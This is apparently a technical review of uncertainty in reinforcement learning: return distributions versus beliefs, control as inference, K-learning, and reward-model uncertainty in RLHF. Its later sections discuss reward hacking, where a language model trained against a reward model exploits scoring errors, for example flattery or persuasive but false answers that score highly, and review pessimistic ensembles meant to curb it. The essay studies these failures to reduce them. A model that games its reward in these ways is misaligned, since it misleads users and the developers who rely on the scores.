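To explore well, an agent has to try actions whose value it doesn't know and that might turn out to be the best. This requires a belief about the reward function, but some researchers have instead treated the spread of an agent's returns as its uncertainty, or the randomness of its policy as doubt about which action is best. Confusing spread with uncertainty can make an agent keep taking a gamble it already understands, while relying on the policy's randomness can stop it from trying the one action it needs to learn about.

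### What "value distribution" has meant

In 1998, Dearden and colleagues introduced Bayesian Q-learning, in which the agent holds a belief about the average return of each action. In 2017, Bellemare and colleagues used "value distribution" to mean the distribution of the random return itself. Both methods replace the single number of ordinary Q-learning with a distribution, but only the belief about the average narrows as the agent learns.

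*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) puts "distributional RL" in quotation marks because any Bayesian method could reasonably claim the name too. It warns that confusing epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty "can lead to arbitrarily poor decisions", and notes that some researchers call the first simply "uncertainty" and the second "risk". *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2020) follows this usage in its title and calls the spread of outcomes the "return distribution". In 2023, Luis and colleagues used "value distribution" for uncertainty about the mean and "return-distributional" for the approach of the 2017 paper.

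### A gamble the agent already understands

Osband and colleagues show what happens when an agent explores by its return distributions instead of its belief. The agent chooses between a gamble that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability and a sure reward of 1 − ε, where ε is less than ½. It knows these odds exactly, so its belief has no spread, and Thompson sampling from that belief always picks the sure reward because it has the higher mean.

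Now let the agent sample from the return distributions instead. It draws 0 or 1 for the gamble, compares the draw with 1 − ε, and picks the action with the higher number. It therefore gambles half the time, and each gamble costs ½ − ε on average. Over T steps, the expected loss is

½(½ − ε)T.

With ε = 0.1, the agent loses 0.2 per step on average, or 200 over a thousand steps, and it never improves, because it has nothing left to learn.

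Osband and colleagues point out that the opposite substitution also causes harm if the agent is supposed to be cautious. For example, the lawn returns 110 on dry ground and −90 on wet. After thousands of crossings, the delivery robot is nearly certain that the average return is 10. A risk measure applied to this belief gives the lawn a score of about 10, which doesn't reflect the possible return of −90.

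Osband and colleagues' exploration method trains several networks, each with a fixed random network added to its output. Their predictions converge where there are data and continue to differ elsewhere. The agent picks one network at random for each episode and follows it throughout, which approximates Thompson sampling. They tested this on a task in which a cart has to swing up a hanging pole, with a penalty of 0.1 for moving and a reward only when the pole is upright and centred. Their agent learned the task. D4PG, which predicts return distributions, never got a positive reward, and neither did a set of networks without the random additions. D4PG doesn't treat its return distribution as a belief, so this result doesn't test the mistake directly, but it shows that predicting a return distribution doesn't make an agent explore.

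### Estimating both kinds of uncertainty

An agent can use both distributions if it keeps them separate. The variance of QR-DQN's quantiles, the obvious measure of aleatoric uncertainty, mixes ignorance with chance where the network has little data, because the quantiles there are partly arbitrary.

Clements and colleagues separate the two with a pair of networks that approximate two independent draws from the agent's belief. If the networks predict returns Aᵢ and Bᵢ at rank i, the estimates are

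epistemic variance = ½ × the average of (Aᵢ − Bᵢ)²,

aleatoric variance = the covariance of Aᵢ and Bᵢ across the ranks.

Suppose one network predicts lawn returns of 8 and 12, and the other predicts 4 and 8. Their predictions differ by 4 at both ranks, so the epistemic variance is 8. Both predict that the weather moves the return by 2 in either direction, so the aleatoric variance is 4.

Their agent subtracts a multiple of the aleatoric standard deviation from each action's mean, which makes it cautious. It then adds random noise with a variance proportional to the epistemic estimate, which makes it explore. In a small grid world, the agent could walk along a windy cliff for an average return of 4.8 or take a safe route for a certain 4. Over 30 training runs, it fell off the cliff less often than both QR-DQN and a version that measured aleatoric uncertainty by the plain variance of the quantiles.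 That version took longer to find the safe route. On five simplified Atari games, a version without the aleatoric penalty scored higher than QR-DQN.

The epistemic estimate covers only one step. Both networks learn from the same kind of target, the reward plus the current prediction for the next state. The robot's estimated epistemic uncertainty about loading a parcel can therefore shrink after repeated training on that target, even if the target includes a poor prediction for the street corner that comes next.

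Luis and colleagues carry this doubt back from later states. For a fixed policy, their equation for the uncertain mean V, next to the one for the random return Z, is

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′),

Z(s) =ᴰ r(s) + γ Z(S′).

The equation for Z uses a randomly drawn next state S′, while the equation for V averages over next states, so V is random only because the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities P. The algorithm for V learns its quantiles with the same rule that QR-DQN uses for Z, so whether a network's quantiles describe Z or V depends on its training targets. In a grid world with three rooms, the predicted distribution of V narrowed around the true value as data accumulated. The errors were largest at the extremes of the distribution, which matter most to a cautious agent. The convergence proof assumes that the agent never revisits a state within a run, though the algorithm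 still gave reasonable estimates when the agent did.

*Exploring Uncertainty in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Antonov and Dayan, 2024) tests what happens when an agent mistakes spread for ignorance. Its agents add to each action's mean the "value of perfect information", the amount the agent expects to gain by learning the action's true average. Suppose the robot knows that the road returns 11 and that the lawn returns 110 or −90, for an average of 10. Learning more about the averages would gain it nothing, so it should take the road. If it instead treats the return distribution as its belief about the lawn's average, it sees an even chance that the average is 110, which is 99 more than the road returns. It therefore adds 49.5 to the lawn's score and crosses the lawn on every trip.

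The new algorithm, Bayesian categorical Q-learning, uses a fixed grid of returns, as C51 does, but also represents uncertainty about the probability of each grid point. The test environment had two loops. The reward distribution had one peak in the first loop and two in the second, where a wrong move also sent the agent back to the start. Each agent ran for 4,000 trials in each of 40 versions of this environment.

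| Algorithm | Source of the exploration bonus | Trials on the best path | Reward in the last 2,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical Q-learning | Return distribution | 93% | 2,360 |
| Bayesian categorical Q-learning | Belief | 84% | 2,378 |
| Quantile Q-learning | Return distribution | 80% | 2,354 |
| Bayesian Q-learning | Belief | 74% | 2,212 |

The agent that took the best path most often was one that mistook randomness for ignorance. The rewards varied so much between versions of the environment that the differences in the last column mean little. Antonov and Dayan suggest that the task was too easy to separate the two categorical methods. When they gave all four agents the same stream of experience, the bonus fell nearly to zero for the Bayesian agents and stayed fairly high for the others, as the theory predicts. They call the Bayesian agents "significantly more competent learners",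 but they base this on the agents' more stable estimates, not on higher rewards.

### A random policy read as a posterior

The second confusion comes from "RL as inference", whose key reference is Sergey Levine's 2018 tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. This approach adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable, "optimality", to the decision problem, which is yes with probability proportional to exp(r/β). It infers the agent's actions given that the variable is yes. In a one-step problem with a uniform prior over actions, the result is the soft-optimal policy.

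For the delivery robot with β = 1, the signal is e times as likely after a lawn crossing as after a road trip, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the robot crossed, given the signal, is 0.73. This calculation is correct, but the signal never existed, and 0.73 is not the probability that crossing is the better action.

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) object in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that such a posterior "does not generally bear any close relationship to the agent's epistemic probability" that an action is optimal. Their simplest example, retold here with delivery routes, has 100 options. Route 1 is worth 1. Route 2 is worth either 2 or −2, with equal probability, and one trip reveals which. Each of the other 98 is worth 1 − ε, or 0.9 if ε is 0.1.

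A robot with more than six deliveries to make should try route 2 at once. If the route is bad, the robot loses 3 once, compared with taking route 1. If it is good, the robot gains 1 on every trip. Thompson sampling tries route 2 half the time, because there is an even chance that it is the best. The soft policy uses only route 2's average value, 0. With β = 1, it tries the route with probability

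e⁰ / (e¹ + e⁰ + 98e^0.9) = 1/245,

or about 0.4%. Most of the remaining probability goes to the 98 routes that the robot already knows are not the best.

Changing β doesn't solve the problem. A very large β makes the choice uniform, which raises the probability to 1%. With β = 0.1, the robot would use route 2 on 99.8% of trips if it knew the route was good, but it would need about 800,000 trips on average to find out.

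O'Donoghue and colleagues computed the average regret in this problem with ε = 0.001. It was 1.5 for the best possible strategy and 2 for Thompson sampling, regardless of the number of routes. The soft policy's regret grew in proportion to the number of routes, even with the best β.

They also tested a larger problem called DeepSea, in which an agent moves down a square grid, going left or right at each step. The only large reward is in the bottom right corner, and the agent reaches it only by going right every time, with a small penalty for each move. Thompson sampling still performed well as the grid grew, but soft Q-learning, which extends the soft policy to many steps, did not. The results were similar with neural networks, where the Thompson agent used 20 networks with the random additions described above. In a wider benchmark, soft Q-learning did much worse than Thompson sampling on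 the tasks that test exploration.

### K-learning

O'Donoghue and colleagues repair the soft policy by changing the order of two operations. The soft policy averages an action's value over the agent's belief and then takes the exponential, while K-learning takes the exponential first:

soft policy: π(a) ∝ exp( E[Q(a)]/β ),

K-learning: π(a) ∝ E[ exp(Q(a)/β) ].

Here Q(a) is the action's average return under one hypothesis, and E averages over the hypotheses. (The paper multiplies by β instead of dividing.) For route 2 with β = 1, K-learning averages e² and e⁻² to get 3.76, whereas the soft policy uses e⁰ = 1. This average is the exponential utility with a positive λ, applied to the agent's belief instead of its returns. The agent is therefore optimistic about actions whose average return it is unsure of, but it isn't drawn to gambles whose odds it knows.

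The table gives the probability of trying route 2 on the first trip. The first two rules don't use β.

| Rule | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible strategy | 100% | 100% |
| Thompson sampling | 50% | 50% |
| K-learning | 1.5% | 99.7% |
| Soft policy | 0.4% | 0.0001% |

With β = 1, K-learning does only slightly better than the soft policy, so the repair also needs a suitable β, which the full algorithm sets by a schedule. For problems with several steps, the algorithm replaces the exact expectation with the mean plus a bonus that shrinks each time the agent tries the action. With these changes, its regret bound matches the best known bound for Thompson sampling up to logarithmic factors. Its regret in the 100-route problem was at most 2.2, and it did about as well as Thompson sampling on DeepSea.

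K-learning is a method for exploration, not safety. Under the exact formula with β = 1, a robot that assigns probability 1/2 to each of its two reward functions crosses the lawn 99.8% of the time. Raising the possible penalty from 12 to 1,200 makes almost no difference, because the exponential of a large negative number is close to zero.

### Committing to a plan

An agent that knows the correct probability that each action is best can still explore badly if it samples a new action from those probabilities at every step. Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, show this with a chain of states. Moving right gives a small negative reward, and leaving the chain gives zero. The reward in the last state is either always 1 or always −1, and the agent considers both equally likely. Moving right is therefore the best action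 at each state with probability 1/2. An agent that samples its moves with that probability leaves the chain half the time at each state, so with 20 choices it needs about a million episodes on average to reach the end.

Setting out and then turning back is not the best plan under either hypothesis. Thompson sampling avoids this by drawing one hypothesis and following it for the whole episode, so it reaches the end in two episodes on average. Tarbouriech and colleagues get the same result by drawing each action according to the probability that it is best, given that all the earlier actions were. An agent that has moved right therefore keeps going. Soft Q-learning takes exponentially long, as does the agent that draws each move independently. Tarbouriech and colleagues write that the posteriors underlying soft Q-learning are "in no way related" to the true ones.

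### The case for control as inference

Levine's framework has a good defence when the robot already knows the transition probabilities and the reward function, because the robot then has no reason to explore. The imaginary signal is a mathematical device that lets general-purpose inference algorithms solve the planning problem. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that control of a known system and inference can be two views of the same problem. They also say that soft methods are easy to combine with neural networks and can perform extremely well where exploration isn't the main difficulty. They object to using words such as "posterior" in the same sense for unknown systems, where the agent has a real posterior to compute.

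VIREL, a framework that Fellows and colleagues proposed in 2019, sets β according to the Bellman error, the mismatch between the agent's value estimates and the targets of the Bellman update. The Boltzmann policy is very random while the error is large and becomes deterministic as the error goes to zero. Its randomness reflects a sort of uncertainty about the best action, unlike that of a Boltzmann policy with a fixed β.

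But the agent uses a single β for every action and, in practice, estimates the error from the transitions it has seen. In the 100-route problem, an agent that has correct values for 99 routes and has never tried route 2 would find almost no error. Its policy would become deterministic while it still didn't know the value of route 2, the only value worth learning.

### A posterior over whole policies

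*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) also treats planning as inference, but infers a whole policy instead of separate actions. It gives each deterministic policy π a probability proportional to exp(J(π)), where J(π) is the policy's expected return. The agent gets its action probabilities by averaging over these policies. Because J already averages over the weather, the method isn't risk-seeking, unlike the direct version of control as inference.

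In any one-step problem, this gives the same probabilities as an entropy bonus, so the delivery robot again crosses with probability 0.73.

The methods differ when the agent can return to a state. Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel for a reward of 1, which ends the job, or idle for a reward of 0. After idling, it faces the same choice again with probability 1/2, and otherwise the job ends. The policy "always deliver" is worth 1 and "always idle" is worth 0, so Tolpin's posterior gives delivering a probability of e/(e + 1) = 0.73. With an entropy bonus, the robot delivers with probability only 0.55, because idling gives it a chance to choose again and collect another bonus, which raises the value of idling to 0.80. The robot with the entropy bonus makes a new random choice on each visit, whereas a robot that draws a whole policy from Tolpin's posterior repeats the same action every time.

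Tolpin says that the spread of this posterior represents "epistemic uncertainty over optimal behavior", and interprets it as uncertainty about preferences because the environment is known. But the formula uses no evidence about anyone's preferences, so in the one-step case the method reinterprets the soft-optimal policy without giving the robot a belief about its objective.

The interpretation depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but it does change how concentrated the posterior is. Tolpin accepts this and argues that the size of a reward should reflect the strength of a preference. In one map from his tests, a driver who may get a flat tyre reached the goal 29% of the time with the original rewards and 44% of the time with rewards a fifth as large. If the scale is meant to express someone's preferences,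 a designer who adjusts it to get better results also changes the preferences that the posterior represents.

The agent samples each action from the averaged probabilities for its current state, unlike Thompson sampling, which commits to one policy. In the chain that Tarbouriech and colleagues describe, sampling from such averages at each step makes exploration slow. This matters less here, because Tolpin's agent plans in a known environment and has nothing to discover.

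You also can't tell from the action probabilities how bad the outcomes can be. Tolpin compared his method with soft actor-critic, an entropy-based algorithm, on a problem in which a student chooses courses and may fail them. On the third version of the problem, Tolpin's method and soft actor-critic had similar average returns, −87 and −84, but their worst 5% of runs averaged −208 and −175.

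## What a "reward distribution" means in language-model training

Papers on training language models use "reward distribution" in at least three senses. It can mean the spread of people's ratings of one response, the uncertainty in a reward model's score, or a target for how often the language model should give each response. Only the uncertainty resembles the belief about reward that gives a robot a reason to defer, and even that usually leaves out part of the belief.

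### From comparisons to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing two responses to the same prompt and picking the better one. Developers then train a reward model, typically a language model with a new output layer, to predict these choices. It gives each response a score r, and under the usual Bradley–Terry model,

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

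This is the Boltzmann model with two options and β = 1, so a response that scores one point higher is preferred 73% of the time. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to score highly, with a KL penalty for departing from its starting version.

A single score can't show how people's preferences differ. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A by 1 point and 40% prefer response B by 10. If everyone picks their favourite, A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry reward model scores A higher by 0.41, even though B is better by 3.4 points on average. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, cite earlier work showing that Bradley–Terry training on such a mixed group amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how many comparisons they win. They conclude that a reward model should predict a distribution of scores.

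FlowRL's title also refers to "reward distributions", but the distribution that Zhu and colleagues match is a target policy, which can be random even if the rewards are certain.

| Sense of "reward distribution" | What varies | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | The person judging a fixed response | Knowing who is judging |
| Reward-model uncertainty | The score, among those that fit the data | More comparisons of the relevant kind |
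| Target policy | The response | A weaker KL penalty |

### Predicting how people's ratings vary

Wang and colleagues replace the reward model's output layer with a small diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. During training, it receives a rating with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. To score a new response, it starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps, which produces one sample from the predicted distribution of ratings. The score is normally the average of 32 such samples. The features of the prompt and response come from a language model with 8 billion parameters that stays fixed during training. The predicted spread can therefore reflect both disagreement between people and differences between responses that these features don't capture.

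One version learns from 569,000 examples with ratings on up to 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. The other learns from 273,000 pairs of responses, labeled only with which one was preferred. The researchers assign a rating of 0.5 to the preferred response and −0.5 to the other, and add the Bradley–Terry loss. If similar responses win half of their comparisons, their assigned ratings have two peaks, however people's real opinions are distributed.

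To test the first version, they used a dataset in which several people had rated each response from 0 to 4. For 43% of responses, the helpfulness ratings differed by at least 2 points. The Wasserstein distance between predicted and human ratings was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicts the same overall distribution for every response. For correctness, the diffusion model had the smaller Wasserstein distance, but the baseline did slightly better on two other distance measures.

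The predictions had separate peaks for 63% of the responses that received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of the responses whose ratings differed by at most 1. Separate peaks are therefore only weak evidence that people disagree.

On standard reward-model benchmarks, this version averaged 66.2, against 62.3 for ArmoRM, a reward model trained on the same data with an ordinary output layer. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to their new layer, but their fixed language model comes from another reward model, FsfairX, which averages 64.3 with its original layer. The gain over FsfairX is 1.9 points, and about two thirds of that comes from a single benchmark. The best ordinary reward model in their comparison averages 76.9. It also has 8 billion parameters but was trained on far more data.

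The predicted spread was most useful when the reward model could skip comparisons. Skipping the 30% of helpfulness comparisons where it was least certain raised its accuracy on the rest from 80.8% to 88.1%. Some of that gain may not need a distribution, because the measure of certainty also depends on the gap between the two average scores, which an ordinary reward model provides. Without skipping, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the average score improved accuracy by between 0.06 and 0.38 percentage points.

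They also trained a language model against each of three reward models. It scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, with the diffusion model, 73.6 with FsfairX and 71.5 with ArmoRM. The diffusion model's usual score is an average, so this result doesn't show that the spread helped. MT-Bench also doesn't measure reward hacking directly.

### Estimating the reward model's own uncertainty

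A reward model trained on few comparisons could score a response wrongly even if everyone had the same preferences. *RewardUQ* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich, compares ways to estimate this epistemic uncertainty.

The most common way to get a reward distribution is to train an ensemble, a set of reward models that learn from the same comparisons but start from different random weights. The average of their scores is the reward, and the standard deviation measures the uncertainty. To save computation, the models often share one language model and have separate output layers, called heads.

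RewardUQ adds two terms to the training loss of its ensembles. One keeps each head near its random starting point, so that the heads don't all become alike. The other pulls the scores towards zero. Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on differences between scores, so without this second term, two heads could make identical predictions while one scored every response 5 points higher. The standard deviation of their scores would then be large despite the identical predictions.

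A Bayesian linear head computes the score as θᵀz, where z is the list of features that the language model produces for a response, and treats the weights θ as uncertain. In the simplified version that RewardUQ tests, the variance of the score is

zᵀH⁻¹z, with H = λI + Σ(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ.

The sum runs over the training pairs, z⁺ belongs to the preferred response and z⁻ to the other, and λ reflects how certain the prior is.

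Suppose there are two features, politeness and accuracy, λ is 1, and the responses in each of the 99 training pairs differ by 1 in politeness but are equally accurate. H is then a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1. The standard deviation is 0.1 for a response with features (1, 0) and 1 for a response with features (0, 1). More pairs of the same kind would give the model no information about how much people value accuracy.

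The study trained four methods on three datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 response pairs each, and tested them on a separate benchmark. A prediction counts as confident if the score ranges of the two responses don't overlap. Confident predictions raise a method's ranking if they are right and lower it if they are wrong.

The Bayesian head did best in most settings but fell behind an ensemble of heads on one of the datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model fixed did clearly better when developers had already tuned that model to predict preferences. Gains shrank as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

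The calibration error of the confidence bounds was below 0.01 in the models examined closely. But this measure only penalizes bounds that are too narrow, so a reward model that always put the chance of A beating B between 0% and 100% would have zero error. The study also didn't train language models against these reward models, so it doesn't show which kind of uncertainty estimate best prevents reward hacking.

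### What separate spreads leave out

Every reward function in a belief scores every response, so the belief also describes how scoring errors are correlated across responses, for example whether response B's score is likely to be too high if response A's is. A separate distribution for each response doesn't contain this information.

Suppose a language model can give response A or response B, and we believe two reward functions are equally likely. The table shows two examples of such a belief.

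| Belief | Reward function | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | Function 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Shared errors | Function 2 | −2 | −3 |
| Opposed errors | Function 1 | 10 | −3 |
| Opposed errors | Function 2 | −2 | 9 |

Under both beliefs, A is worth 10 or −2 and B is worth 9 or −3, with equal probability. A averages 4 and B averages 3, so a model that has to answer immediately should give A.

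Suppose the model can first ask the user which reward function is right, but asking reduces its reward by 1. With shared errors, A is better whatever the user says, so asking only lowers the expected reward from 4 to 3, and the model should answer immediately. With opposed errors, the model would give A under function 1 and B under function 2, for an average reward of 9.5, or 8.5 after subtracting 1 for asking. The off-switch result depends on the same distinction, because deferring to a person is useful only if that person's decision could change what the robot does.

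Wang and colleagues estimate the probability that the runner-up is better than the top response by sampling each response's score separately and comparing the samples as if their errors were independent. For A and B, this gives a probability of 1/4 that B is better. The correct probability is 0 if the errors are shared and 1/2 if they are opposed.

To find the highest plausible chance that one response beats another, RewardUQ combines the top of the first response's score range with the bottom of the second's. For example, two responses might be equally accurate but differ in politeness, with (politeness, accuracy) features of (1, 1) and (0, 1). Each score has a standard deviation of about 1, so if the ranges extend one standard deviation either way, this method implies that the difference between the scores could be off by about 2. But the uncertain value of accuracy adds the same amount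 to both scores, so it cancels out of the difference, which has a true standard deviation of 0.1.

The Bayesian head defines a distribution over whole reward functions, because each θ scores every response. An ensemble does too, since each member is a reward function. A developer could keep the correlations between responses' scores by comparing responses under one θ, or one ensemble member, at a time.

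### One formula for optimism and pessimism

In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) start with a distribution of scores p(r) for each response. They derive an optimistic and a pessimistic way to reduce this distribution to a single number, the effective reward, which replaces the reward.

The optimistic version uses the imaginary "optimality" signal from control as inference, which is yes with probability proportional to exp(r/β). When r is uncertain, the probability of a yes is proportional to the average E[exp(r/β)]. By Bayes' rule, the policy is then

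π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) E[exp(r/β)].

The soft-optimal policy has exp(r/β) in place of that average, so the two are equal if the effective reward is

β log E[exp(r/β)].

This is never below the mean, so uncertainty makes a response more attractive. It is the K-learning formula with a response's score in place of an action's value. Optimism helps in K-learning because the agent learns from what it tries, but a language model trained against a fixed reward model learns nothing more about what people want. Hahami and colleagues call the optimistic version Bayesian-optimal given the signal. Without the signal, a Bayesian agent that maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty would use the mean.

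For the pessimistic version, an adversary replaces p with a less favourable distribution Q and pays for the change:

min over Q { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p) }.

The steps that gave the soft-optimal policy also solve this problem, with the sign of the reward reversed. The adversary's best choice is Q(r) ∝ p(r) exp(−r/β), and the minimum is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

This is the entropic risk measure, with β now as a divisor, and it applies to uncertainty about the reward instead of the spread of returns.

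For the delivery robot, crossing the lawn is worth 10 or −2 with equal probability, and taking the road is worth 3. With β = 10, the adversary raises the probability of −2 from 50% to 77%, and the lawn's effective reward is 2.30. The lawn's mean reward is 4, and the optimistic version gives 5.70. A robot that picks the option with the highest effective reward takes the road if it is pessimistic, and crosses the lawn if it is optimistic or uses the mean.

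As with returns, the entropic measure is approximately the mean minus a variance penalty when the adversary is weak. Here the penalty is variance/(2β), and the approximation is exact if the scores are normally distributed. The table compares the full formula with this approximation for the lawn.

| β | Pessimistic formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 2.20 |
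| 1 | −1.31 | −14 |
| 0.1 | −1.93 | −176 |

The formula approaches the mean as β grows and the worst case, −2, as β shrinks. It thus covers three rules that Coste and colleagues introduced in 2024 for combining an ensemble's scores by averaging them, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of their variance from the average. Each rule corresponds to an assumption about the scores and the strength of the adversary. For β below 3, the variance penalty puts the lawn's score below −2, which is lower than either candidate reward function gives it.

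Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because the further terms are hard to estimate from a few scores. They calculate that with five members, even the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%.

They also set the adversary's β equal to the policy's KL penalty, though they note that the two serve different purposes and needn't match. With both at 10 and a fair coin as the reference, the pessimistic soft-optimal robot still crosses the lawn on 48% of trips, compared with 52% for one that uses the mean. Pessimism has little effect because a β this large keeps both the adversary weak and the policy close to the coin.

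Because the formula applies to each response separately, the adversary can use function 1 for one response and function 2 for another. Consider a policy that gives A and B half the time each. If the errors are opposed, the policy is worth 3.5 under both functions, so a pessimist should prefer it to always giving A, which has an effective reward of 2.30. If the errors are shared, the policy is worth 9.5 under one function and −2.5 under the other. Its effective reward is then 1.80, so always giving A is better. Averaging the separate effective rewards of A and B gives 1.80 in both cases, which undervalues the policy when the errors are opposed.

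The paper has no experiments. It shows what existing rules assume, but not that its default penalty works better than one developers tune by hand.

### Disagreement is not doubt

Suppose a thousand neighbours rate lawn crossings. Half of them give 10 and half give −2, so the robot knows the average is close to 4. The pessimistic formula gives the lawn a score of 2.30, the same score it would give if all the neighbours agreed on the value but the robot didn't know whether it was 10 or −2.

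Pessimism protects the robot against its own error when it doesn't know the value. When neighbours disagree, pessimism instead gives 77% of the weight to those who dislike lawn crossings. That may be fair, since they have the most to lose, but it is a decision about whose preferences count and doesn't correct any mistake. If the designer chose β to keep a language model's writing fluent, β is an odd way to weigh people's preferences against each other.

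The remedies also differ. Relevant comparisons can resolve the robot's uncertainty about the value, but more ratings will only confirm a disagreement among neighbours. Disagreement in a population becomes ordinary uncertainty when the robot is serving one member of it and doesn't know which. The same is true of a chatbot whose users want different things from the same prompt.

Agreement among raters doesn't imply certainty about a response's quality either. Three raters may all like a confident medical answer that is false. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model, like others, can give high scores to persuasive but incorrect responses.

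Hahami and colleagues say that the variance is useful only if it tracks epistemic uncertainty, which is a good reason to leave disagreement between people out of the penalty. Yet they also offer their formula for any distributional reward model, including models that learn a spread from people's preferences. It would be safer to estimate disagreement and epistemic uncertainty separately, decide openly how to weigh conflicting preferences, and penalize only uncertainty about the result.

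### Does pessimism reduce reward hacking?

Researchers often test for reward hacking by training a language model against one reward model and scoring its responses with a stronger "gold" reward model that stands in for human judgment. As training continues, the two reward models' scores diverge.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024) found that combining an ensemble's scores pessimistically reduced reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2024) reached similar conclusions for both reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and returns the one with the highest score. But as Hahami and colleagues recount, the paper also found that all members of an ensemble can fail in the same way, and that taking the lowest score can work worse than averaging if the ensemble is small or its members are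 too alike.

Suppose five reward models learn from people who never thought about lawn damage, and all five score a lawn crossing at 10. The average and the lowest score are both 10 and the variance is zero, so no rule for combining the scores makes the robot more cautious. Training the models more separately can remove some shared errors. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), earlier work found that ensembles whose members each adapt the language model with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads. This makes sense because heads that share all their features also miss whatever those features leave out. Separate training doesn't help if the omission is in the data, as it is with lawn damage here.

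More recent methods also penalize unfamiliar responses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) interprets its penalty as pessimism about features that are rare in the model's responses before reinforcement learning. The formula resembles the Bayesian head's standard deviation but uses typical responses instead of compared pairs. It therefore measures how unusual a response is, which is only an indirect sign that its score is wrong. A familiar kind of flattery that raters overvalue would get a small penalty.

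*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the same idea to best-of-N selection by subtracting a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each score. Best-of-N needs this kind of protection as N grows. If one response in a thousand has a hugely inflated score, choosing from ten responses returns one of these about 1% of the time, and choosing from a thousand does so about 63% of the time.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, penalizes doubt and disagreement together. Her agent picks the action with the highest value of

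μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)),

where μ is the average value that an ensemble of five estimators predicts, σ_m is their standard deviation, and σ_h is the standard deviation of three annotators' ratings. The weights λ, α and β set how strongly each counts.

The main test is a small grid world. The goal gives a reward of 10, and a trap gives 4 on each visit but is bad under the true objective. The table shows the number of trap visits for several versions of the agent.

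| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 16.2 |
| Estimates both uncertainties but doesn't use them to discount | 13.5 |
| Discounts for annotator disagreement only | 9 |
| Discounts for model uncertainty only | 4 |
| Discounts for both | 0 |

In this test, estimating uncertainty did little unless the agent also acted on it, and the two sources of uncertainty together worked better than either alone. But the annotators are simulated. Singha programmed one to rate traps erratically and another to rate them as moderately attractive, so disagreement marks exactly the places the agent should avoid. Real annotators may all mistakenly rate the same trap highly. The version that uses only model uncertainty comes closest to testing that case, and it still visits the trap far less often than the ordinary agent.

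Some of the reported numbers also seem inconsistent. For a 10 by 10 grid, one table lists 10 trap visits for the full method and another lists 274, both for the final 100 episodes. On the smallest grid, the full method has an observed return of 9.1 and a true return of −4.0, a difference of 13.1, but the paper lists the gap as 3.2. An agent would get a true return of −4.0 if it wandered for all 40 steps, with a penalty of 0.1 per step, and never reached the goal. The observed return of 9.1 instead fits an agent that reaches the goal in about ten steps. It is therefore unclear whether the agent learned to tell the goal from the trap or simply avoided both.

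The formula also has a problem with negative values, because a larger divisor brings them closer to zero and so raises the score. With Singha's settings, an action with an average value of −10 and standard deviations that add up to 4 scores −2, so the agent would prefer it to an action certain to be worth −3. Her proof that uncertainty lowers the score covers only positive values, and the method could favour uncertain actions when every option has a negative value. The variance rule avoids this by subtracting a penalty instead.

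Singha also tested the method on two simulated walking tasks, but not on a language model. The method assumes that large errors in the reward come with large uncertainty. A grid world can't show how often this holds for human feedback, because the designer places both the traps and the disagreement.
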